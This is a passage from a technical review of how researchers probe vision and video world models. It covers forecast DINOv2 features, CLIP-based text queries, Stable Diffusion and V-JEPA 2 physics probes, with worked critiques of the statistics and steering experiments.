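Latent-Foresight samples possible futures, and it learns to compress DINOv2 features and forecast them at the same time. It scored 72.8 and 61.7 on Cityscapes at the two horizons. Using the copy scores from the DINO-Foresight paper, we get recovered fractions of 0.81 and 0.58, and a version trained longer on more data reaches 0.83 and 0.62. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the improvement over DINO-Foresight, because a sampling model with separately trained compression scored 71.4 and 60.2, about the same as DINO-Foresight's 71.8 and 59.8.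 Sampling may matter more at longer horizons. In the Latent-Foresight paper's examples, DINO-Foresight's forecasts are nearly static beyond about two seconds, while cars and roadside structures keep moving in Latent-Foresight's forecasts. *DF³* (2026) extends the Cityscapes test to forecasts of DINOv3 features.

### Scene layout and DINO's blind spots

Driving scenes have similar layouts, with road at the bottom of the picture and buildings at the sides. A head could get part of its score by labelling a vague forecast according to this layout. Patch features make this easier because they also reflect the rest of the scene. *DDP-WM* (2026) points out that when an object moves, the features of static patches change slightly even if their pixels don't.

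Subtracting the copy score removes credit for any layout that stays in place. DINO-Foresight also recovers slightly more for movable objects than for all classes, so layout alone can't explain its results. It recovers much less for individual objects, 0.31 at the longer horizon. The forecasts may show which areas contain cars without preserving the boundaries between individual cars, although the stricter scoring could also explain some of the difference.

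Copying the last frame's features is a weak baseline when the camera is moving, because nearly everything in the picture shifts. A stronger baseline would shift those features along their recent motion. F2MF, an older model that partly works this way, scored 69.6 and 57.9 on Cityscapes, about two points below DINO-Foresight. The comparison is rough because F2MF uses a different encoder, but it suggests that extrapolating motion could account for much of the recovered fraction.

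The recovered fraction also can't measure what DINO features leave out, because its upper reference point is the score on true DINO features, which leave out the same information. When Karypidis and colleagues halved the height and width of the input frames, the true-feature score fell from 77.0 to 68.2. A perfect forecast of those low-resolution features would have a recovered fraction of 1 but still lack whatever the head could find only at high resolution. A head applied to one forecast frame also can't test whether the model represents velocity.

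At the shorter horizon, DINO-Foresight's predictor recovered similar fractions of the segmentation gap with features from DINOv2 (0.77), a CLIP variant (0.75) and SAM, a model trained for segmentation (0.78). The forecasts scored 71.8, 66.3 and 65.3, respectively. DINOv2 therefore scores higher at this horizon mostly because its features for real frames are better, not because they are easier to forecast.

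### Reading states between two frames

Some models construct intermediate states without forecasting them. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation World Model*, encode the current frame and a goal frame as z₀ and z₁, then place states on the straight line between them:

z(α) = (1 − α)z₀ + αz₁

A small network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. Training adjusts the encoder so that these actions match the ones in recorded trajectories.

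Researchers can apply a probe to each z(α) and draw the positions it gives as a path, but a smooth path is weak evidence that the states are realistic. For a linear probe,

Wz(α) + b = (1 − α)(Wz₀ + b) + α(Wz₁ + b)

so the decoded positions always lie on a straight line between the two endpoints. In TwoRoom, with invented coordinates, suppose the agent starts at (2, 2), the goal is at (8, 2) and the only door is at (5, 8). The probe puts the halfway state at (5, 2), inside the wall, whatever the encoder has learned.

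Training could in principle arrange the features so that the straight line passes through the encodings of real frames on the route through the door. A linear probe would then give wrong positions for some of those frames, because it maps straight lines to straight lines and the real route bends. An MLP probe could follow the bend, but it might also give plausible positions for states that match no real frame.

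Yuan and colleagues' planner reached 99.67% of its goals in TwoRoom and 95.44% in Push-T. This is good evidence that the inferred actions are useful, but not that every point on the line corresponds to a reachable state, because the planner encodes a new frame and draws a new line after each group of actions. A more direct test would interpolate between the representations of the first and last frames of a recorded trajectory, then compare an MLP probe's output on each interpolated state with the true position at that moment.

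## Text queries through CLIP features

The segmentation and depth heads in these forecasting studies learned from labelled frames, so each can predict only the kind of label it was trained on. A semantic probe built on CLIP avoids this limit because it accepts any phrase as a query.

### How a phrase becomes a linear probe

The method works as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on a set of frames and record each hidden state h. Run CLIP's image encoder on the same frames and record each embedding e.
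2. Find the matrix A and offset c that minimise the sum of ‖Ah + c − e‖² over the frames, with a ridge penalty if there are few frames.
3. Embed a phrase with CLIP's text encoder to get a vector t, and score each frame by the cosine similarity between Ah + c and t.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. Before that division, the score is

t·(Ah + c) = (Aᵀt)·h + t·c

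This is a linear probe with weights Aᵀt and bias t·c. A new phrase gives new weights without any further training.

Nobody labels the frames for the concept, but CLIP in effect supplies the labels. With the centred hidden states and embeddings as the rows of H and E, the ridge solution is Aᵀ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀE, so

Aᵀt = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀ(Et)

The vector Et holds CLIP's score for the phrase on each training frame, relative to the average. The text query is therefore exactly the ridge probe trained with these scores as labels. If CLIP consistently mistakes one thing for another, the probe learns the same mistake. If the concept hardly varies across the training frames, the scores mostly reflect noise and other features, so a query for snow still needs some training frames with snow.

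For a small example, suppose that hidden states h and embeddings e have two entries each and there is no offset. One training frame has h = (1, 0) and e = (1, 0), and the other has h = (0, 2) and e = (0, 1). The matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) maps each h exactly to its e. If "a dog" has the text embedding (0.6, 0.8), CLIP scores the two frames 0.6 and 0.8. The probe's weights are Aᵀt = (0.6, 0.4), which reproduce both scores. If "a cat" has the text embedding (0.8, 0.6), its probe has weights (0.8, 0.3). The table applies both probes to two new frames.

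| Frame | h | Ah | Dot product, dog | Dot product, cat | Cosine, dog | Cosine, cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Q | (0.6, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Dividing by the lengths never changes which phrase scores higher within a frame, because both scores have the same divisor. It can change which frame scores higher for a given phrase, as with "a dog", where P has the higher dot product but Q has the higher cosine. Choosing between phrases is therefore a linear readout, while ranking frames by cosine similarity is only approximately linear.

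*CAST* (2026) argues for a similar link in image classifiers, where a single linear map from text embeddings to classifier weights should also work for classes it was not fitted on. Here, Aᵀ is such a map.

### Image encoders that learned without text

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) applied this method to ordinary image encoders with about 25 million parameters each, trained only on ImageNet, without captions. They fitted the map on ImageNet's training pictures, with a CLIP model of about 80 million parameters as the target, and measured how often the best-scoring phrase was the right one.

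Self-supervised transformers reached 85% accuracy on a choice between 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores. Another encoder averaged an AUC of 0.8 across 28 object attributes. Most encoders did little better than chance on handwritten digits. One did about twice as well as the others with the same training pictures, so the scarcity of digits in ImageNet, which the map was trained on, can't be the whole explanation. Most of the encoders may encode digits poorly.

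Most encoders did better than CLIP at naming colours, which is surprising because the probe learns from CLIP's scores. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that their CLIP model may be less sensitive to colour. Regression could also help if CLIP's colour scores are roughly right on average but noisy on single pictures, since a linear fit over many pictures averages out some of the noise.

All of this concerns features of a picture the encoder has just received. For a world model, the more interesting question is whether a phrase can also pick out a future the model has predicted.

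### Instructions for world models

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) uses text queries to train agents inside a world model. Its WM-CLIP baseline is a nonlinear version of the method above. A four-layer MLP maps the world model's latent state to the embedding that a vision-language model would produce for the same observation. The agent's reward is the cosine similarity between this embedding and the embedding of a prompt such as "spider running fast". GenRL instead maps the prompt's embedding to a sequence of latent states and rewards the agent for matching them.

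Mazzaglia and colleagues scored the trained agents on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 1. Over 14 tasks, WM-CLIP averaged 0.70 and GenRL 0.80. These scores depend on the agent's training as well as the readout, so they don't measure probe accuracy. WM-CLIP's average does show that the mapped states contained enough information to guide behaviour on most tasks.

The result depended heavily on the choice of vision-language model. The table gives WM-CLIP's scores with SigLIP, a CLIP-like model that takes one frame as input, and with InternVideo2, which takes eight.

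| Task | SigLIP | InternVideo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Walker, run | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped, stand | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Quadruped, run | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Running is a movement, so it can be harder to recognize from one frame than standing. The two models also differ in their training, so the number of frames may not explain the whole gap. Still, a query through single-frame embeddings might miss running even if the world model represents it perfectly.

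Even InternVideo2 did not reliably distinguish forward flips from backward ones, so Mazzaglia and colleagues gave credit for either. They also tuned the prompts, for example by calling a four-legged robot a "spider". Tuning a prompt until it works is a way of fitting the probe, and it relies on knowing the right answer, which the method is supposed to do without.

### The gap between images and text

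CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, even when a caption fits its picture. Whether this gap matters depends on how a researcher uses the embeddings. Suppose every text embedding is t = v + g, where v is the ideal embedding for the phrase and g is a shift common to all phrases. The score for an image embedding e is then

e·t = e·v + e·g

For a single frame, the term e·g is the same for every phrase, so it can't change which phrase scores highest. It varies between frames, so it can distort a ranking of frames for one phrase. Subtracting the average text embedding from t removes this term. Some phrases also score high on nearly every picture, and subtracting the average image embedding from e corrects for this. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which uses linear maps to CLIP to study image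 classifiers, makes both subtractions. The real gap is not exactly constant, so the subtractions reduce the problem without eliminating it.

GenRL's ablations fit this account. GenRL includes a network, the aligner, that moves text embeddings closer to image embeddings. Without it, GenRL's average score on a broader set of tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.17. WM-CLIP scored 0.67 without the aligner and 0.68 with it. GenRL feeds the text embedding into a network trained only on image embeddings, so an unaligned text embedding is unlike any of that network's training inputs. WM-CLIP only compares text and image embeddings, and the gap between them does much less harm.

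### Predicting inside a space that text already shares

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents GWM, which predicts future features directly in the feature space of a frozen video-language model, so no map has to be fitted after training. The video-language model's own readout turns each prediction into an embedding, and the planner chooses the action whose predicted future best matches the instruction.

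In the main simulated test, the planner chose among 12 robot-arm movements, and each instruction named a cube and a destination. The pictures, wording and cube colours were new. GWM completed 87% of 288 tasks. It completed 93% when given the true future features instead of predictions, and 9% without the predictor, so prediction closed 93% of the gap between those two results.

The true-future test also shows how much a text query can depend on the readout. Success fell to 33% with a smaller model from the same family and to 0% with a CLIP-style video encoder, even though the futures were correct. A researcher who had tried only that encoder would have learned nothing about GWM's predictions from the failure.

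One variant of GWM predicted the final embedding directly, which is closer to fitting a map A. It matched GWM on the training tasks, at 92%, but scored only 61% on the new ones. A single embedding per clip gives the predictor much less to learn from than features for every patch. A map that works for concepts in its training frames may therefore do much worse on a new phrase.

### Did Stable Diffusion compute it, or was it in the prompt?

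Some generators use CLIP features as an input, which makes probe results harder to interpret. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, encodes its prompt with CLIP's text encoder. A U-Net then removes noise from a compressed image in 50 passes and receives the CLIP features at several layers on every pass.

Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, tested where Stable Diffusion encodes what people know about objects. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear". People had rated each object from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, including whether it is dangerous, lightweight, made of metal or lovable. The researchers generated 50 images per noun and trained ridge probes to predict the ratings from the layers of the text encoder, the U-Net's bottleneck and the U-Net's output. They tuned the probes separately for each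 of these three locations and held out whole nouns for testing.

Of the probes on the U-Net's final output, 99.74% did significantly better than chance, but the average error was lowest at the text encoder's last layer. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it stayed nearly constant over the 50 passes, and higher still at the U-Net's output, where it rose during the early passes and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the attributes come from CLIP and that denoising acts as a "visual decoder" for them.

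Part of this result was unavoidable. The ratings belong to the noun, so all 50 images of a bear have the same label. The U-Net's hidden state u depends only on the prompt's encoding c and on random noise that has nothing to do with the ratings. It can't contain more information about the rating y than c does, so for the best possible readouts f and g,

min E[(y − f(c))²] ≤ min E[(y − g(u))²]

A linear probe could still have done better on u if denoising had made the ratings easier to extract. The study found that denoising did not do this for these attributes. That finding is somewhat uncertain at the U-Net's output, where the probes used at least 1,550 inputs and learned from only 800 different nouns. They were harder to fit than the probes on the text encoder, which used about 120 inputs.

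The labels also limit what the study can show about the U-Net. The prompt alone doesn't determine whether a particular bear faces left, stands in snow or has dark fur, because these properties depend partly on the noise. Probes for them would test what denoising contributes but, as Braunstein and colleagues note, would require labels for the generated images themselves.

They also found that spatial attributes, such as having corners, had higher errors than non-spatial ones at every location. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the error is in rating points, and some attributes' ratings vary more than others. For example, if an attribute's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe with an error of 0.45 has an R² of 1 − (0.45/0.5)² = 0.19. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a probe with twice that error, 0.9, has a higher R² of 1 − (0.9/1.5)² = 0.64. The main result avoids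 this problem because it compares the same attributes at different locations.

A second analysis gives evidence against the claim in the paper's title. Braunstein and colleagues checked whether pairs of attributes that go together in people's ratings also have similar probe weights. The probe weights matched people's ratings for 64.8% of pairs at the text encoder, 70.9% at the bottleneck and 75.8% at the U-Net's output. By this measure, the U-Net's output was the most human-like representation, although it was the least decodable. Braunstein and colleagues instead emphasise that CLIP separates many attributes that people associate, which may be useful but doesn't show that CLIP resembles people.

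The same problem can arise in any model that receives more than video. GWM's input includes rendered pictures of the robot arm along its planned path, so if a probe finds the arm's future position in GWM's predictions, that information might simply come from the pictures. The cube's future position would be a better target, because the model has to predict how the arm will affect the cube. For any such model, the obvious baseline is the same probe trained on the supplied input. In Stable Diffusion, this baseline outperformed the probe trained on the network's representations.

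### Errors that a query inherits from CLIP

A text query can fail because CLIP misreads the phrase or the picture. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such failures with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. They looked for pictures that scored high for the wrong ImageNet class because one component contributed far more than it normally does for that class. After inspecting these components by hand, they listed over 220 failures of four kinds:

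- words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine;
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat";
- writing in the picture that matches the query;
- objects or backgrounds that often accompany the class.

Larger CLIP models made fewer of these errors. Wording such as "an image of" reduced errors caused by text in the picture, but helped less with ambiguous words. Video often contains text in road signs, captions and game displays, so a high score for "stop" may come from the letters on a sign rather than from a car that has stopped.

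Dreyer and colleagues also compared text queries with linear classifiers trained on labelled CLIP features. The queries did much worse on ambiguous words and writing, but better on accompanying objects and backgrounds. A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled pictures, including coincidences, while a text query isn't fitted to those labels. This advantage may not carry over to hidden states, because the map A is also trained on frames. If every training frame with a stove shows the same kitchen, A can map any hidden state that encodes the kitchen close to CLIP's embedding for "stove", even if the model doesn't represent the stove.

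CLIP also represents relations between objects poorly. The objects alone are usually enough to match a picture with its caption, so training does little to make CLIP encode which object is on top of which. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignored negation and gave some words in a long query much more weight than others. They got better results by scoring each concept separately and combining the scores. To find skis without snow, for example, they looked for pictures with a high score for "skis" and a low one for "snow".

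Separate queries can't recover which colour belongs to which object. If an embedding is just the sum of one vector per concept, "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" have the same embedding, red + cube + blue + ball. This creates a trade-off, because *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that features need a simple linear structure for one set of text-derived probes to work on new combinations of concepts. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests for the missing information by training some linear probes on single attributes and others on whole objects, such as a red cube. On a purely additive embedding, the single-attribute probes would succeed but the whole-object probes would fail.

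Comparing the text embeddings of two phrases is a quick way to check whether a query about a relation can work. If the embeddings t₁ and t₂ have length 1, their cosine scores on any frame differ by at most ‖t₁ − t₂‖. For example, if "the cup is on the book" and "the book is on the cup" have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their scores differ by at most √(2 − 1.98) ≈ 0.14, whatever the hidden state contains. So the closer the two embeddings are, the less a failed query shows about the model.

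### What CLIP and DINOv2 features encode

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on both CLIP and DINOv2 and compared the components. One CLIP component responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to damaged cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 component closest to the Brazil component also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. DINOv2 had components for visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but none that responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons.

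Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language. Captions use the same word for a photograph and a cartoon of the same thing, which encourages CLIP to group them, while DINOv2 learns only from images. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few components they found by inspection, and the two models were also trained on different images. The concept of an accident may still be linearly accessible in DINOv2 even if no single component represents it, because a linear probe can combine several components. In the Text-To-Concept study, linear maps from self-supervised encoders to CLIP did well on broad categories, although the main tests used photographs, not cartoons. A more direct test would be to train the same linear probe for accidents on both models' features from photographs, then test it on cartoons.

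Stevens and colleagues also trained a linear segmentation head on DINOv2's features. In every patch of a beach picture, they then suppressed a component of those features that responded to sand. The head relabelled the sand as earth or water, and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed. This shows that the head used the component, which is relevant when the same kind of head is applied to a forecast.

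These differences matter when a researcher combines the two models, for instance by fitting a map from real DINOv2 features to CLIP features and applying it to predicted DINOv2 features. DINOv2's patch features are well suited to locating the sand. A query for "an accident" might fail even on a perfect forecast, so the researcher should first try it on the true features of the future frame.

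## Motion and impossible events in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE

A single frame rarely shows that an event is impossible. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops, every frame looks normal and only the sequence is wrong, so queries through single-frame CLIP embeddings help little. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on labelled clips. They tested every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder and of VideoMAE-v2, which learned by reconstructing missing pixels rather than features.

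The encoders received whole clips, and the probes used neither V-JEPA 2's predictor nor VideoMAE's decoder, so the results concern perception and not forecasting.

### Possible and impossible clips, layer by layer

IntPhys is a benchmark of computer-rendered clips in matched pairs, one possible and one impossible. It covers three principles: objects persist when hidden, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Joseph and colleagues averaged each layer's tokens into one vector and trained a linear probe to separate possible from impossible clips, using cross-validation that kept groups of clips together. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose to about 85–95% from a third of the way through the network, and fell again at the end. The rise came at the same depth for all three principles, in a region Joseph and colleagues call the Physics Emergence Zone.

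The early layers serve as a baseline because their probes had the same capacity as the middle-layer probes and were trained on the same clips. Probe capacity alone therefore can't explain the rise, so the encoder must have made the difference between the clips easier to extract.

It is less clear that the difference is physical. A probe for detecting shuffled frames showed a comparable rise one third of the way through the network, but probes for counting objects, classifying still images and naming everyday actions did not. An object that vanishes or jumps also breaks a clip's continuity, so the IntPhys probe could be detecting those breaks. Joseph and colleagues themselves link the zone to coherence over space and time.

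Results on the newer IntPhys2 benchmark are much weaker. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) trained linear probes on the largest version of each encoder and tested them on new scenes. Accuracy was 57.9% for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAE-v2, where guessing gives 50%. The same V-JEPA 2 features gave 97.7% accuracy in identifying which of four versions of a clip's appearance the encoder had received. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 37 points higher on IntPhys2 with a probe that uses attention over time than with a linear probe. The attention probe can itself compare different moments of the clip, so some of the gain may come from the probe rather than the encoder.

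### A rolling ball

To study simpler concepts, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a bare floor, seen from above. The clips combined eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasted two thirds of a second. Speed was linearly accessible from the early layers, as was acceleration in a similar set of 280 clips. Direction became accessible only about a third of the way through the layers. The direction probe, which predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, reached an R² of 0.97.

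Joseph and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the ball's positions, but we can calculate one. Suppose a linear probe receives the ball's exact coordinates in every frame. The difference between two frames gives v cos θ, where v is the speed and θ the direction, but the label is cos θ, and a linear probe can't divide by v. If directions and speeds are balanced, the best possible R² is

R² = (mean of v)² / (mean of v²)

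The speeds are 1 to 7 metres per second, with a mean of 4 and a mean square of 20, so a linear combination of positions can reach an R² of at most 4²/20 = 0.80. The score of 0.97 is higher, so the encoder has at least partly separated direction from speed.

A further test supports this, since a probe trained on one half of the frame transferred poorly to the other half in the early layers but transferred well after the transition. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2-L, single patches became enough to decode direction. Earlier layers contained information about direction, but it was scattered and tied to particular places in the frame.

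The early speed result is less impressive because a fast ball changes more pixels between frames whichever way it rolls, and that signal remains after averaging over patches. A ball moving at 7 metres per second also travels more than 4 metres during the clip, so it often leaves the 8-metre-wide floor, which would reveal its speed.

On CLEVRER, a set of videos in which several objects collide, the velocity probes showed a similar pattern across layers but did much worse. Averaged by object shape, R² stayed at about 0.2 or below. The low scores could reflect the encoder, but also the use of a vector averaged over a crowded scene, which mixes several motions instead of describing one as it does for a lone ball.

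### Training one probe after another

Joseph and colleagues next estimated how many dimensions of the hidden state encode each concept. They adapted a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept, and scale its weight vector to length 1 to get ŵ.
2. Project this direction out by replacing every hidden state h with h − (ŵ·h)ŵ. The probe now gives the same answer for every input.
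3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until new probes perform close to chance.

Each new probe direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85.0%. A nonlinear probe may therefore still recover a property after linear probes fall to chance.

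Amnesic probing also tests whether the model uses the concept. After erasing it, researchers run the rest of the model and measure how its output changes. Joseph and colleagues used the rounds of erasure only to count dimensions. A direction probe has two outputs, sine and cosine, so each round removes two dimensions. The table gives the counts from different parts of their paper.

| Where | Direction | Speed | Possible or impossible |
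|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, emergence zone | 40–50 | – | about 20 |
| V-JEPA 2-L, layers 7–9 | 78–136 | 21–28 | 11–15 |
| V-JEPA 2-L, layers 20–23 | 400 | 25–31 | 6–32 |
| Steering experiment, layer 8 | 50 | – | – |

The direction counts vary partly because the stopping rules differ. One count stops when R² falls below 0.3, and others stop at 0.1. The number and choice of clips probably matter too. At layer 8, with the same threshold of 0.1, the method ran for 68 rounds in the layer-by-layer analysis, which used 80% of the clips for training (about 314 if it used the full set), and 25 rounds in the steering experiment, which used 240. In the last four layers, the counts for possible and impossible clips were 6, 19, 6 and 32, which looks more like noise than a property of the network.

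The figure of 400 can't be the number of dimensions that encode direction in these data if each clip supplies one averaged vector, because 392 clips span at most 392 dimensions. The same figure appears in four consecutive layers, which suggests that the procedure hit a limit of 200 rounds.

With about 300 clips and 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly. Its weights therefore mix the concept with chance patterns in the training clips, and projecting out the probe's direction removes only part of the concept. If that direction is at 60° to the one that encodes the concept, one round removes cos² 60° = 25% of the signal's variance and leaves 75% for the next probe to detect. Too few clips can also end the sequence early, because a weak remaining signal becomes hard to detect. Repeating the count with half the clips would show how much it depends on sample size.

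### Probe direction and encoding direction

Even with unlimited clips, the count could be wrong, because the direction a probe uses to read a concept is generally different from the direction that encodes it. Let s be the concept and n something unrelated, each with variance 1, and suppose that

h = (s + n, n)

Raising s by 1 adds (1, 0) to the hidden state (s + n, n), so (1, 0) is the encoding direction. The best probe is (1, −1), because (s + n) − n = s. The second entry contains nothing about s, but the probe gives it as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels n.

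Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. A surgeon who did so might cut in the wrong place. They also give a way to recover the encoding direction a from the probe's weights w:

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so a = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

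When researchers use a probe's weights to represent a concept, they call them a concept activation vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues tested these vectors on image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022). They made controlled changes to images, such as adding a timestamp, to measure exactly how the concept shifted the hidden state. The probe's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the difference between the two groups' average hidden states was closer to the true direction of the shift at every layer they compared.

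This affects the counts from repeated probing. In the example, s has a single encoding direction, but projecting out the probe direction (1, −1) leaves (s + 2n)/√2. A second probe can still predict s from that with an R² of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so repeated probing counts two dimensions. Projecting out the encoding direction (1, 0) instead leaves only n, so one round is enough.

The same holds for any hidden state h and any label y that is a single number. Let a be the covariance of h with y. After we project out a, h has zero covariance with y, so the best least-squares probe has zero weights. Removing one dimension is therefore enough to stop such a probe from reading speed, and removing two is enough for the sine and cosine of direction, however widely the network spreads the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found a similar result in word vectors,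 where one projection along a difference of averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of projection.

If new probes keep working after earlier readouts are removed, the model encodes the concept redundantly, but the number of successful probes doesn't show how many variables the model has for it.

### Orthogonal probes and shared variables

Joseph and colleagues also compared the direction probes with the IntPhys probes. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, with average angles of about 69–75°, and overlapped no more than random sets of the same size. The researchers concluded that the tasks do not share variables, and took this as evidence against a "physics engine" in which one set of variables serves many purposes.

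Orthogonal probes can read the same variable, however. Suppose that

h = (s + n, n, s + m, m)

where m is another unrelated quantity with variance 1. The probes (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are at right angles, yet both return s exactly. If we convert each one with a = Σw, both give the encoding direction (1, 0, 1, 0).

Repeated probing of the real data gave the same result. Each successive IntPhys probe was constructed to be at right angles to the earlier ones, yet all of them predicted the same label, possible or impossible. Right angles between the direction and IntPhys probes therefore don't show that the two distinctions share no variables.

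Small samples make the angles even harder to interpret. If two probes each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same encoding direction and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is 0.25, an angle of about 76°. The direction and IntPhys probes were also trained on different videos, so they had different unrelated signals to cancel.

Using the angle as a test for a physics engine has a more basic problem. A network could use the objects' positions and velocities to compute whether an event is possible, then store the answer along a new direction. The answer would depend on the motion variables, but its direction in the hidden state would not be close to theirs.

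It would be better to compare encoding directions. These are easy to estimate from matched clips by subtracting the hidden state of the possible clip from that of the impossible one. Hristov and colleagues used this method to compare physical changes with changes in appearance. In the last layer of the largest V-JEPA 2, about 6% of the squared physical change lay in a four-dimensional appearance subspace. This overlap is small, but about 20 times the 0.28% expected by chance. The same comparison for direction of motion would test the claim about shared variables more fairly.

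### Steering the ball, with a probe as the judge

Joseph and colleagues then edited the hidden states at layer 8 to change the ball's direction. They trained a series of orthogonal probes on 240 clips, then adjusted the hidden states of 103 other clips until the probes' outputs matched a target of 90°. To check the result, they used a separate probe trained only on the 103 clips. The direction it decoded differed from the target by an average of 82.9° before the edit and 11.9° after an edit with 20 probes. With one to five probes, the difference stayed above 50°. Joseph and colleagues concluded that steering direction requires coordinated changes to dozens of dimensions.

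A separate judge is a useful precaution because it shows that the edit changed more than the outputs of the probes that defined it. But Joseph and colleagues applied the judge to the same layer they had edited. No part of the network ran between the edit and the measurement, so the result describes how the two sets of probes overlap. The edit might not have changed V-JEPA 2's forecast.

The judge can also be the reason many probes are needed. Suppose a hidden state stores direction twice, one probe reads the first copy, and the judge reads the second. Editing only the first copy won't change the judge's output, but editing both will. This doesn't show which copy the later layers use, if they use either.

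Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with language models, where one direction can often change a behaviour. The language-model experiments examined the model's output, so the two results come from different kinds of measurement. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steered a rolling ball in video generators and judged the effect by the motion in the generated video. A single probe direction, with one vector per token, reversed the ball's motion at well above the control rate.

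### Blocking attention between nearby tokens

In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens in the layers of the emergence zone, then measured how well they could decode direction, IntPhys labels and ImageNet classes. Distance in space is counted in patches on a 14 × 14 grid, and distance in time is counted in two-frame steps, of which a clip has eight.

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | IntPhys | ImageNet |
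|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Joseph and colleagues found that neither of the first two blocks removed direction on its own, but the two together almost eliminated it. Image classification barely changed, so the damage was not general. This result is better evidence about the network than the steering result, because the network had to keep running after the change. It suggests that the encoder computes direction in these layers by combining tokens that are close in space or time.

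Joseph and colleagues also infer that direction and plausibility rely on a shared mechanism. The table supports this only loosely, because both tasks need attention in these layers but seem to need different parts of it. Blocking nearby patches lowered IntPhys accuracy by 11 points and hardly affected direction. Blocking attention within three time steps reduced IntPhys accuracy to chance but left direction at 0.83.

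The experiment still relies on a probe, so it shows how decodable information arises but not whether V-JEPA 2's forecasts use it. ImageNet is also an easy control for a motion experiment because classifying a still image requires no comparison between frames. A motion task that the authors expected to survive would be a harder control.

### Steering "physical judgment" in VideoMAE

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) claims to control a model's physical reasoning with one probe direction. The model was VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder with layers numbered from 0. Alam trained an IntPhys probe at layer 5 and added α times the probe's unit weight vector to every token at that layer. The average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1.0 at α = 5 and fell to about 0 at α = −5.

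That probability came from the layer-5 probe. VideoMAE produces no judgment of plausibility, and Alam did not measure any output of the model. If the probe's score is w·h + b, adding αw/‖w‖ to h raises the score by

α w·w/‖w‖ = α‖w‖

A large enough α therefore makes the probe classify any clip as "impossible". The same would happen with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Alam also added the vector at each layer separately, which changed the probe's answers at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. The probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layers 6 to 11, so edits at those later layers can't affect it. Their lack of effect is therefore not evidence for the paper's claim that the physics representation is located in the earlier layers. Edits at layers 6 and 7 could have changed the answers of a probe at layer 8.

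Only the edits at layers 0 to 4 were followed by any network processing before the measurement at layer 5. They changed the answer to "impossible" for every clip that had been answered "possible", about 25% of all clips. Transformers copy much of each layer's hidden state forward, so part of the added vector would reach layer 5 anyway. Alam reports no control with random vectors of the same length.

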